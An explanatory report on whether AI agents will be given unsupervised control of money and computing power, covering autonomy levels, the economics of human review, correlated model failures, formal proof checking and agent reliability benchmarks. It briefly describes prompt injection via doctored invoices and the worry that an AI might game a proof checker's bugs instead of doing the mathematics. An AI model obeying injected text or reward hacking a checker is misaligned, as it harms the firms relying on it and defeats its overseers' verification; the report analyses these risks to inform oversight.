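# Will AI systems be trusted with unsupervised control of money and computing power, and what does the answer mean for AI timelines?

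## What it means to give an AI system control of money or computers

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that can act through software tools, such as by sending a payment or running a command on a computer, as well as produce text. Companies now sell agents that write software, answer customers and process invoices, mostly with a person checking the work at some point. Some forecasters expect AI to transform the economy, or to sharply speed up its own development, within a few years. A common reply is that nobody will let AI systems act unsupervised where mistakes are expensive, and that this reluctance will slow these changes. Judging that reply requires knowing exactly what the owners of money and computers would be withholding.

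### How an agent gets power over something

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces text. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) use the term "scaffolding" for the software that turns a model into an agent. It is usually a simple program that sends the model prompts and converts its replies into a form that a web browser or an accounting system can act on. The program returns the result of each action to the model as text, the model produces the next step, and the loop repeats until the agent finishes or gets stuck. Agents often got stuck in 2024. Participants at the workshop behind the report asked one to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Agents have improved enormously since then, but they still run on the same loop.

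An agent gets power over a bank account from the account's owner, who gives it credentials and permissions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses three basic ideas from computer security: identification (which agent this is), authentication (whether it can prove that) and authorization (what it may do). A service often issues the agent a token, a digital pass that the agent sends with every request. A token might let the agent only read invoices, or also create payments. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools, relies on such tokens.

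The potential damage depends a good deal on how much the token allows. Coupa (2026), which sells software for managing company spending, gives outside agents the same permissions as their user, so an agent working for the finance director can access whatever the director can. Ramp, another finance platform, can pay an invoice with a virtual card created for the exact amount, which limits the firm's loss to about one invoice if something goes wrong with that card.

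Such a card applies what security engineers call least privilege, which means giving each program only the access its job requires. This is harder to do for agents than for ordinary software, because nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need to take. Booth and colleagues posed this problem to the public as an open question. It is somewhat urgent because of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, message or file that makes an agent act against its user's wishes. An agent misled by a doctored invoice, for example, can do whatever its credentials allow.

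### A ladder of control

Engineers have divided automation into levels for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. The levels of driving automation are a more familiar example. For money, five levels are enough. Suppose a manufacturer owes a parts supplier $8,400.

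At the lowest level of control, the agent can only read the accounts. It can alert a clerk to a bill that is twice the usual size, but it cannot act on the bill. ApprovalMax, which makes approval software for finance teams, launched an agent like this in October 2026. According to The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals*, the agent flags unusual amounts, billing frequency, account coding and currency, and the company decided before development began that the agent would never approve anything. Dan Schonfeld, the chief financial officer, explained that whoever approves a wrong payment remains accountable for it, and that this responsibility cannot be automated.

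Next, the agent proposes a payment. It fills in the supplier, amount and account code, and a person checks the draft and pays. Ramp's software, for example, turns emailed invoices into draft bills. It can also create the bill itself when the policy checks pass and its recent coding for that supplier has been accurate, but the bill still goes to the firm's usual approvers.

The next level is payment after prior approval, in which the agent prepares a payment and a person must accept it before it takes effect. Coupa announced in August 2026 that its batch agent had "autonomously" run fourteen payment batches in five weeks. The batches held 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, or about $8,400 each. But a person or a separate system still has to approve the release before the money moves, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*.

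That arrangement can involve less oversight than it seems to. If one person releases a whole batch at once, a single click covers about 170 payments. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warn in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper, that people who must quickly approve many decisions consider each one less, until the approval becomes a rubber stamp. If the approver is a separate system, such as a program that looks for duplicate invoice numbers, then no person has approved anything and the agent belongs one rung higher.

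On that higher rung the agent has bounded authority, meaning it can act alone within fixed limits, and the firm relies on after-the-fact review, in which payments go out at once and a person checks some or all of them later. The manufacturer might let its agent pay any known supplier up to $10,000 per invoice and have a clerk check the week's payments on Friday. An agent that paid ten fraudulent invoices a day at that limit would lose the firm $500,000 in five days, so a sensible firm also caps the daily total.

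Some products already have limited authority over money. Accounting Today's *Ramp releases AI agents for expense approvals, analytics* describes agents that approve low-risk staff expenses on their own and can send an approver recommendations on others. In PYMNTS's *Tungsten Automation Says Scale Will Keep Humans in the Payment Loop*, Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, an invoice automation company, describes a similar split for supplier payments. Automated workflows handle routine payments, while those involving large sums or unusual countries can still go to a person.

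Shavit and colleagues would have a person approve actions such as large irreversible transfers beforehand, and would reserve after-the-fact review for actions that are easier to reverse. Supplier payments don't fit neatly into either category, because a firm can usually dispute a card charge but may never recover a bank transfer to a fraudster.

At the highest level of control, the agent makes payments that nobody reviews. The closest match in the research literature is the top level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades agents by the role left to the user. At that level the user is an "observer" who can read an activity log and use an emergency off-switch but cannot otherwise step in. None of the payment products above goes that far, but Tipalti, a payments company, advertises an agent that customers can allow to do more on its own as their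 confidence grows.

The same levels of control apply to computers. An agent can read a server's logs, suggest a change, run a command once an engineer accepts it, run commands alone within a budget, or run whatever it likes with nobody checking. These computers include compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Whatever the resource, autonomous control means authority to act on it without a person approving each action first, so it begins with bounded authority, where the agent acts alone within a budget. An agent that has to wait for approval does not have autonomous control, however much of the work it does.

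### Able, permitted, unwatched

An agent's place on the ladder depends on its owner as well as its skill. Arguments about AI often fail to distinguish between ability, permission and supervision. Ability is whether the agent would pay the right sum to the right supplier if someone let it. Permission is what its credentials and its owner's rules allow. Supervision is whether a person watches the agent work or checks the results.

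Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from how capable an agent is. They describe one agent that can use only a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day, and another that has many tools but keeps stopping to ask its user for feedback. Singapore's government gives firms similar advice in MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which recommends limits on agents' autonomy and on their access to tools and data, as well as checkpoints for human approval.

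Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some of the best evidence on how much control people give AI agents. It covers customers' use of the company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks for approval of every action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and this rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. So experienced users gave the agent wider permission, but at least part of the change was in how they supervised it, since they approved fewer actions in advance and stepped in more often while it worked.

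Anthropic also argues that there is a "deployment overhang", a gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise. At the 99.9th percentile, Claude Code worked for only about 42 minutes before stopping. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that the company's Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The comparison is shaky, as Anthropic partly concedes, because METR's figure measures how long a task would take a human, not how long the model runs. It is also the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A firm would be reckless to give a model access to its bank account at that success rate, so some of the overhang may be prudence.

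In a sample of almost a million tool calls (single actions by agents) from Anthropic's customers, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures are rough because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see what its customers checked later. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a bad edit is often easy to undo, so the sample is weak evidence of what people would let an agent do with a company's cash.

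### What timeline forecasts predict

A timeline forecast is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated milestone, so it depends heavily on the milestone. Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, wrote in 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence that for someone expecting powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

Most well-known milestones concern capability, meaning what AI could do. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives Daniel Kokotajlo's median date as mid 2028 and Eli Lifland's as mid 2030. The group also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human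 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Cotra's own milestones depend on what would happen to a sector's output if all the people left. Farm output would fall to zero, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. A sector reaches "adequacy" when machines alone could keep some output going, "parity" when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people, and "supremacy" when output would rise if the people left. A sector can reach a milestone without anyone actually removing the people. Cotra thinks it will be hard to tell when AI research reaches adequacy, because no company would bother to hand its research to systems that could barely do it.

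Deployment milestones concern what AI does across the economy. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities*, an essay on a discussion forum, distinguishes the percentage of economic activity that AI can perform from the percentage it does perform. The second rises towards the first through diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and society after its invention. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology", divide this process into four stages in AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?*, starting with capabilities, followed by products, early adoption, and finally the adaptation of whole organisations.

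There are already signs that AI's economic effects lag its abilities. GDPval, OpenAI's test of realistic job tasks, was hard enough that matching human experts on it looked like a landmark. Models did so shortly after its release, yet *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from the research group Epoch AI, found the economic effects still muted in early 2026. Epoch AI's explanation is that the test misses part of what makes up a job. Slow diffusion of the technology or owners withholding permission would produce the same pattern, and the muted effects alone don't show which explanation is right.

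Readers can easily miss which kind of milestone a forecast describes. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026), the AI Futures forecasters clarified that their dates assume things go as fast as is technically feasible. A company that refused to let AI run its experiments could therefore delay the real event without proving the forecast wrong.

Fast takeoff, one of two larger outcomes that depend on these milestones, is a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within about a year or less. Tom Davidson measured takeoff differently in the 2023 essay *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, timing the period between the point where AI could easily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks and the point where it could automate all of them. Davidson gave a 25% chance that this would take under a year and a 50% chance that it would take under three, assuming human-level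 AI arrives by 2100. This period starts and ends earlier than the one in the usual definition, so the durations are not directly comparable.

Economic transformation means AI causing growth or job replacement far outside the range of recent decades. It depends on deployment, whereas a takeoff could in principle happen inside a few companies before most firms had changed how they pay suppliers. In a 2026 interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Cotra told Rob Wiblin that some people expect human-level AI by 2030 but still think 2050 will differ from today only about as much as 2025 differed from 2000. Cotra sees a good chance of a change more like the one since hunter-gatherer times.

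### The objection in four premises

The claim that caution will slow AI down is an argument with four premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Unsupervised action where errors are costly requires very high reliability. Reliability here covers how consistently a system performs, how well it signals likely failure and how bad its failures are. Defenders have in mind the single wrong transfer that wipes out a year of savings on clerks; critics think that caps, reversible payments and later checks make a much lower standard good enough.

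2. Near-term AI systems will lack that reliability. Critics point to the speed at which agents are improving, while defenders reply that a high average score can hide rare and expensive failures.

3. Owners will therefore withhold control. A defender expects owners to behave like ApprovalMax's customers, who told the company that AI should never go on record as having approved a payment. A critic expects competition, convenience and growing familiarity to wear that caution down, whether or not the agents deserve it.

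4. Without autonomous control, fast takeoff and economic transformation will come later. Defenders argue that work can go no faster than the people who approve it, to which critics answer that a few approvals at the right points may cost very little time, above all inside an AI company.

The last premise contains two predictions, and one could be right while the other is wrong. Owners might let agents write code and run experiments in a laboratory unsupervised years before they trust them with a payroll. The objection would then fail for takeoff but hold for the wider economy. The word "near-term" also matters, because agents' unreliability today can justify expecting a delay, but the length of that delay depends on how quickly agents become reliable and how soon owners notice.

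## When it makes sense to stop checking an AI agent's work

The argument that caution will slow AI down starts from the claim that agents need very high reliability before they can act alone where errors are costly. How high depends on the cost of a mistake and the cost of catching one, which a firm can roughly estimate. Suppose a clerk who costs $48 an hour spends five minutes checking each payment an agent proposes, so each review costs $4. The clerk catches four in five wrong payments, and each one missed costs the firm $2,000.

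### The break-even error rate

Call the chance that a payment is wrong p, the share of errors the reviewer catches d, the loss when an error goes through L, and the cost of a review c. Review pays for itself as long as

p × d × L > c

The left side is the average loss that one review prevents. If one payment in 100 is wrong, the clerk's check prevents 0.01 × 0.8 × $2,000 = $16 of losses and costs $4. If one in 1,000 is wrong, it prevents $1.60 and still costs $4, so the firm is better off not checking. The two sides are equal when p = c ÷ (d × L), which here is $4 ÷ $1,600, or one error in 400 payments.

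If a mistake costs $2 million and everything else stays the same, checking is worth its cost until the error rate falls below one in 400,000. An agent that gets one payment in 10,000 wrong is therefore 25 times more reliable than it needs to be for the small bills, but 40 times too unreliable for the large transfers. The claim about very high reliability can therefore hold for large transfers but not for small bills, even within one accounts department.

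In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives much the same rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements. Lonkar also explains why an average accuracy score is a poor guide to L. A system that gets one letter wrong in a paragraph of text may have the same score for misread characters as one that turns 1,250.00 into 12,500.00.

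A firm can check only part of an agent's work. Suppose the agent that errs once in 1,000 payments, where checking every payment loses money, marks 5% of its payments as doubtful, and those contain 60% of its errors. About one in 83 of the marked payments is wrong, so checking one prevents about $19 of losses for $4. The firm can check those and release the rest. This is why *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, recommends asking vendors whether a tool can signal its own errors instead of how accurate it is. It also finds that a tool is worth using even with full review when checking costs much less than doing the work, as in copying fields from a form, but not when checking takes nearly as long as deciding.

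The formula assumes that every review takes five minutes, but a reviewer can choose how thoroughly to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute is a little less likely than the last to reveal an error. In one example, a reviewer takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one and ten minutes to fix it, while a missed error takes up ten hours later. Checking is then no longer worth the time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong.

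In the model, until the agent reaches that threshold, a reviewer who knows its true error rate lets errors through at the same 0.85% rate however good the agent is, because each improvement makes it sensible to check less. Until then, a better agent speeds up the firm's work without making it more accurate. This exactly constant rate depends on Lijo's assumptions about how quickly people find errors. Under other assumptions, it would vary as the agent improved.

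Overestimating an AI agent's reliability wastes more time than underestimating it. In Lijo's example, if more than about 8.5% of the agent's drafts are wrong, a reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times more reliable than it is loses about 33 minutes per task, including the time later lost to missed errors. The loss is smaller for a better agent. A reviewer who thinks the agent is ten times less reliable than it is wastes about seven minutes per task.

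### Errors over many steps

Many jobs take an agent dozens or hundreds of steps, so small error rates add up. If any mistake spoils the job, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds at a 100-step job about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time. To fail only one such job in 400, it would need an error rate of about one step in 40,000.

That arithmetic is too pessimistic for agents that notice their mistakes. If an agent repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, a 99% success rate per step is as good as 99.9%, and the 37% becomes 90%. How many errors it can repair depends on the feedback it gets. A mistyped command usually returns an error message, and the agent can try again. But a payment to the wrong one of two suppliers with similar names returns the same confirmation as a correct payment. The agent may then save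 the wrong supplier's details and use them again next month, so that one slip causes repeated errors and the multiplication is too optimistic.

Because errors compound, it also matters where the checks go. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and a reviewer who catches every error looks only at the finished 100-step job. If the agent starts again whenever something is wrong, it needs 2.7 attempts on average, or 273 steps. If the reviewer instead checks every ten steps and sends back only the faulty block, the agent needs about 111 steps, and the reviewer does about 11 short reviews instead of 2.7 long ones. This works for drafting code or reconciling accounts, where redoing a block only takes time. It fails when a step within a block sends money to somebody, because the review comes after the payment.

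### How many clean trials a firm needs

So far we have assumed that the firm knows p, the agent's true error rate. In practice it has to estimate p from the agent's record, and a record with no errors is weaker evidence than it seems. The chance that an agent makes n independent payments without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3 ÷ p. So after n payments without an error, the firm can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

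| Loss if an error goes through | Checking stops paying below | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 1 error in 40 | 120 |
| $2,000 | 1 error in 400 | 1,200 |
| $20,000 | 1 error in 4,000 | 12,000 |
| $2 million | 1 error in 400,000 | 1.2 million |

(All rows assume a $4 review that catches 80% of errors.)

Coupa's batch agent prepared 2,395 payments in five weeks. At that rate, it would supply 1,200 trials in two and a half weeks, but 1.2 million would take about 48 years. A firm that already reviews every payment gets this evidence at no extra cost, though its reviewers have to check carefully enough that the payments they mark clean really are free of errors.

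The figures above are also minimums. An agent that averages one error in 400 payments has only a 5% chance of passing a 1,200-payment test. One that averages one error in 4,000 passes about 74% of the time, so an agent must be far better than the threshold to have a good chance of proving itself quickly. A single error during the test raises the number of payments needed from 1,200 to about 1,900.

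Trials also have to be independent of one another and resemble the work to come. Lonkar points out that invoices from one supplier may not be independent observations. For example, 1,200 payments to a dozen suppliers test the agent on only a dozen invoice layouts. A new version of the underlying model may also behave differently from the one the firm tested. The most serious statistical problem is that an attacker who discovers a working prompt injection will use it repeatedly, and a clean record from before the discovery can't be used to estimate the chance of such an attack.

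For the largest transfers, a track record alone will almost never justify letting an agent act unsupervised. But firms don't have 1.2 million clean trials for their finance directors either. They let people move $2 million because they ask for a second signature, can sack or sue a thief, and have long experience of how people go wrong. Firms have few such substitutes for statistical proof with agents, which is a better argument for caution than the lack of proof itself.

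### Where the average misleads

The break-even formula compares averages, which is reasonable for a firm that makes thousands of small payments. It can mislead a firm that could be bankrupted by a single loss. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 payments every working day, each with a one in 400,000 chance of losing $2 million. Over a year of 250,000 payments, its expected loss is $1.25 million. Reviewing them all would cost $1 million and prevent $1 million of expected losses, so by the formula the firm should be indifferent. But without review, it has about a 46% chance of at least one such loss during the year. If it has only $1.5 million in the bank, that loss would end the business, so it should pay for the reviews.

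Losses can also be hard to estimate. Hua, Peng and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Trust* (2026) that users often have to give an agent access to funds, code or credentials before anyone can verify the result, and that the damage may far exceed the price of the service. They expect users who cannot limit the loss in advance to keep agents on low-stakes work.

#### Copies that fail together

A human clerk's mistake affects one firm, but copies of the same AI model can make the same mistake at many firms at once. Suppose 1,000 firms run copies of one model, and each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of paying a fraudulent invoice on any given day. If the copies fail independently, about one firm is hit each day, and the chance that more than five are hit is less than one in 1,000. If they all fail on the same trick, no firm is hit on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 lose money on the remaining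 day. The average number of firms hit is the same in both cases, but an insurer or a bank would care a great deal about the difference.

Shared failures also weaken a popular and cheap way to check agents, which is to have several do the same job and take a vote. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with agents that are each normally wrong 20% of the time. If nine agents vote independently, the majority is wrong only 1.96% of the time. But if something confuses all nine in a tenth of cases, raising each one's error rate to 90% in those cases, the majority is wrong 11.75% of the time.

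Worse, when all nine agents give the same answer, it is wrong about 24% of the time. A firm that sends only the close votes to a reviewer will miss these errors. If reviewers can check about a quarter of cases, starting with the closest votes leaves 9.98% of final answers wrong, slightly worse than checking at random (9.41%). Starting with unanimous answers leaves 6.73% wrong. These figures come from assumed error rates, so they show how a vote can fail but not how often real votes do.

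Using models from different companies might help, though perhaps not much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. This is weaker evidence of shared flaws than it looks, because an event that surprises everyone makes even unrelated forecasters miss in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on the baseline, and that two models that both fail on hard questions will agree more often than a simple calculation predicts. But the cause hardly matters to a firm choosing a second model as a reviewer, because if the hard invoices fool both models, the second one has a low d on the invoices where the firm needs it most.

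#### Reviewers who miss things

Human reviewers also have a low d on some days. Lonkar proposes that firms record four outcomes of a review: an error the reviewer fixed, an error the reviewer accepted, a correct result the reviewer needlessly changed, and an unclear case that went to someone else. Few firms could count the accepted errors without a further audit, and that count determines d.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that shallow review becomes rational when the consequences of missing an error feel remote, even for people who mean to be careful, and that having a fleet of agents produce more code doesn't increase the supply of reviewers. A better agent makes close review even less likely, since a clerk who has approved 2,000 correct payments in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. In a small experiment, Lijo had an AI model review short briefs containing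 nine figures each. When Lijo told the model that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, it checked seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. None did when the model was given the true rate. The experiment tested one model and no human reviewers.

Under this formula, a firm can justify ending its checks sooner if its reviewer is worse. If the clerk catches only one error in five, checking $2,000 payments stops being worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls to one in 100, instead of one in 400. The firm can then correctly conclude that its reviews cost more than they save, even though the payments are no safer and the agent makes errors four times as often as the original standard allowed.

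Sometimes an agent shouldn't take an action at all, even with review. Suppose the agent errs once in 1,000 transfers of $2 million, and the clerk still catches 80% of errors. About one in 5,000 reviewed transfers will be wrong, for an average loss of $400 per transfer. If a treasurer could prepare the transfer by a safer route for an extra $60, the firm should use the treasurer. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proves a general version of this for agents deciding whether to act on stored information: beyond a certain level of stakes, no result from an imperfect check makes acting worthwhile.

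### Making mistakes cheaper

The simplest way for a firm to lower the standard an agent must meet is to cap its spending. Limiting the loss from any one error to $2,000 instead of $2 million raises the acceptable error rate from one in 400,000 to one in 400, and a daily total limits the loss if the error repeats. People still handle large transfers, while the agent makes the small payments, which in many firms are most of the work but a small part of the money.

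A firm can also stop checking sooner if payments are reversible. If it can recover 90% of a mistaken $2,000 payment, it loses only $200. Checking then costs more than it saves once the error rate falls below one in 40, and 120 trials without an error are enough to show that the rate is that low. Reviewing payments afterward helps only if the firm can still get the money back.

Insurance can cover losses that would ruin a firm. If a transfer has a one in 400,000 chance of losing $2 million, the average loss is $5, so an insurer might charge $7. The firm with $1.5 million in the bank would be wise to pay it. Hua and colleagues propose a standard for agent transactions that uses similar arrangements. When the customer risks only the fee, as with writing a report, a third party holds it in escrow and releases it once the customer has the work. When the agent needs the customer's money before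 anyone can judge the result, as with trading or currency exchange, an underwriter prices the risk, may demand collateral from the agent's provider, and repays the customer after specified failures. Builders' performance bonds work similarly. Hua and colleagues tested the scheme only in simulation.

The insurer still has to estimate p, but it can pool evidence from thousands of customers, so it can reach 1.2 million trials much sooner than any one of them. Insuring them together is dangerous if they all use copies of one model, because their claims could arrive in the same week.

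The last way to lower the bar is to make checking nearly free. According to *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), checking an agent's action with ordinary code takes microseconds, while asking an AI judge takes seconds and costs money. A program that confirms that a payee's bank details match the supplier file might cost a hundredth of a cent per payment and never miss a mismatch. For $2,000 payments, that check is worth running unless mismatches are rarer than one in 20 million, so the firm should always run it and need not worry about how often the agent gets that detail wrong.

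Code can check only some rules. *Not Self-Decidable* gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days, but deciding whether a conflict is material takes judgement. AI models are unreliable at sorting the rules that code can settle from those that need a judge, and the models that let the fewest violations through also cost the most.

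### A proof can stand without trust in its author

Mathematics has the clearest case of checking that is both exact and easy. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Alpöge says a printed version would be far too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The day after the release, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof.

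They could do so because they didn't need to trust Alpöge or Claude. A small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof against a few basic rules of logic, and it applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that an independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers guarded against sabotage by running the checks on an inert export of the proof, which malicious code in the original files could not reach.

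People still have to trust the proof checker. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026. Some people began to worry that an AI would exploit such a bug instead of doing the mathematics, which would be a form of reward hacking (getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading). Breitner had not seen an AI agent try this without explicit instructions, but built a checker that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem. That checker was one of several that accepted Alpöge's proof.

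People also have to read the statement being proved. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The post estimates that, of 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. This was a small problem for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted a short statement of it in Lean's standard library. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

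Software is harder to check. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a company called Theorem, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees cover only 239 test programs, inputs under 64 megabytes and a mathematical model of the computer. Within those limits, a user can rely on the absence of crashes without trusting Claude, though a program that doesn't crash can still do the wrong thing.

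Tolmach and Klaus (2026) stress that gap in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a firm that sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but they cite concrete evidence. When researchers asked AI models to write formal descriptions of real software, the models scored near 100% for correct syntax but around 46% for matching what the code did. If the description is wrong, the owner can learn nothing about the program even from a flawless proof.

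A payment can hardly be checked this way at all. The manufacturer should send its supplier $8,400 only if the parts arrived, the price is the agreed one, and the bank account belongs to the supplier rather than to a thief who altered the invoice. No one can derive those facts from axioms. A program can compare the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note, but those records may be false, since a dishonest warehouse worker can sign for parts that never came. Alpöge's proof also did no harm while volunteers spent a day testing it, whereas a bank transfer may be impossible to recover by the time anyone looks. The manufacturer could still use a proof to show that its payment software never sends more than $10,000 a day or pays an account outside an approved list. That would cap its losses from a misled agent, but the $8,400 could still go to the wrong person.

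## How reliable today's agents are, and how they fail

On the earlier assumptions about wages and losses, a firm can stop checking $2,000 payments once its agent gets fewer than one in 400 wrong. The second premise is that near-term agents will miss standards like that. Published test scores rarely show whether an agent meets them, because a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) usually records only the share of tasks an agent completed on a single attempt. If an agent that scores 80% fails the same fifth of the tasks every time, its owner can learn to keep those tasks away from it. If it fails a different fifth on each run, the owner has to check everything.

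### Four kinds of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University, 2026) measures such differences. The team borrowed its approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. They divided reliability into four dimensions and measured them with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1.

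Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when given the same task again. Its four metrics cover whether the agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails, takes the same kinds of actions, takes them in the same order, and uses a similar amount of time and money. The first metric scores each task (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0.

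Robustness compares the agent's normal success rate with its success rate when tools fail, data formats change or instructions are reworded.

Predictability measures whether the agent can tell when it has failed. After each task, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Calibration is high when the tasks it rates at 80 succeed about 80% of the time. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The Brier score combines the two and equals 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome.

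Safety here covers only how often the agent broke the task's rules and how bad the violations were. The overall reliability score averages the other three dimensions and leaves safety out, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would get a misleadingly high average.

The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026 on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, talks to a simulated customer, changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, so the team used only the remaining 26. According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times, with the setting that controls randomness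 at zero where the model allowed it. The team also reworded each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real customers, and made one tool call in five fail. An AI judge checked the transcripts for broken rules.

### What two years of progress changed

Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. The project's dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, lists the underlying scores. The table compares three models on the 26 airline tasks, using Princeton's entries *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

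| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Runs with no broken rule | 35.9% | 94.9% | 93.6% |

Nearly all the improvement in overall reliability came from predictability, which the team measures by the Brier score. That score rises with accuracy, even if the agent gets no better at judging its own limits. An agent that claimed 90% confidence after every task would score 0.35 at Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy and 0.83 at GPT-5.5's, close to the two models' actual scores. The team describes its metrics as independent of raw accuracy, but the Brier score depends on it. Much of the reliability gain on the airline tasks may therefore be the accuracy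 gain counted a second time, which would strengthen the team's main finding.

Consistency barely changed while accuracy nearly quadrupled. Claude 3 Haiku succeeded on some runs and failed on others for seven of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.2 for six, and GPT-5.5 for five. These counts assume three runs of each task, which fits the dashboard's figures, although the paper describes five. On GAIA, Princeton's *Agent* entry for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.61, and the team found the model no more reliable there than its predecessor.

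A weak model can score high on consistency by repeatedly failing. The least accurate of the 15 models, at 16.7% across both benchmarks, scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, while one that succeeded about half the time scored 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues also found that small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs.

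The models coped well with failing tools, but this result is weaker than it sounds. In the test code that the paper prints, the software retries each failed call up to three times, with rising odds of success, so an error reaches the agent on only about one call in 50. Reworded instructions caused more trouble, even though a person who asks for a flight on "Friday AM" should get the same one as a person who asks for "Friday morning". On the dashboard, the most sensitive model kept only about three quarters of its successes when the team rephrased its tasks, and the least sensitive kept 96%.

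#### Knowing which answers to doubt

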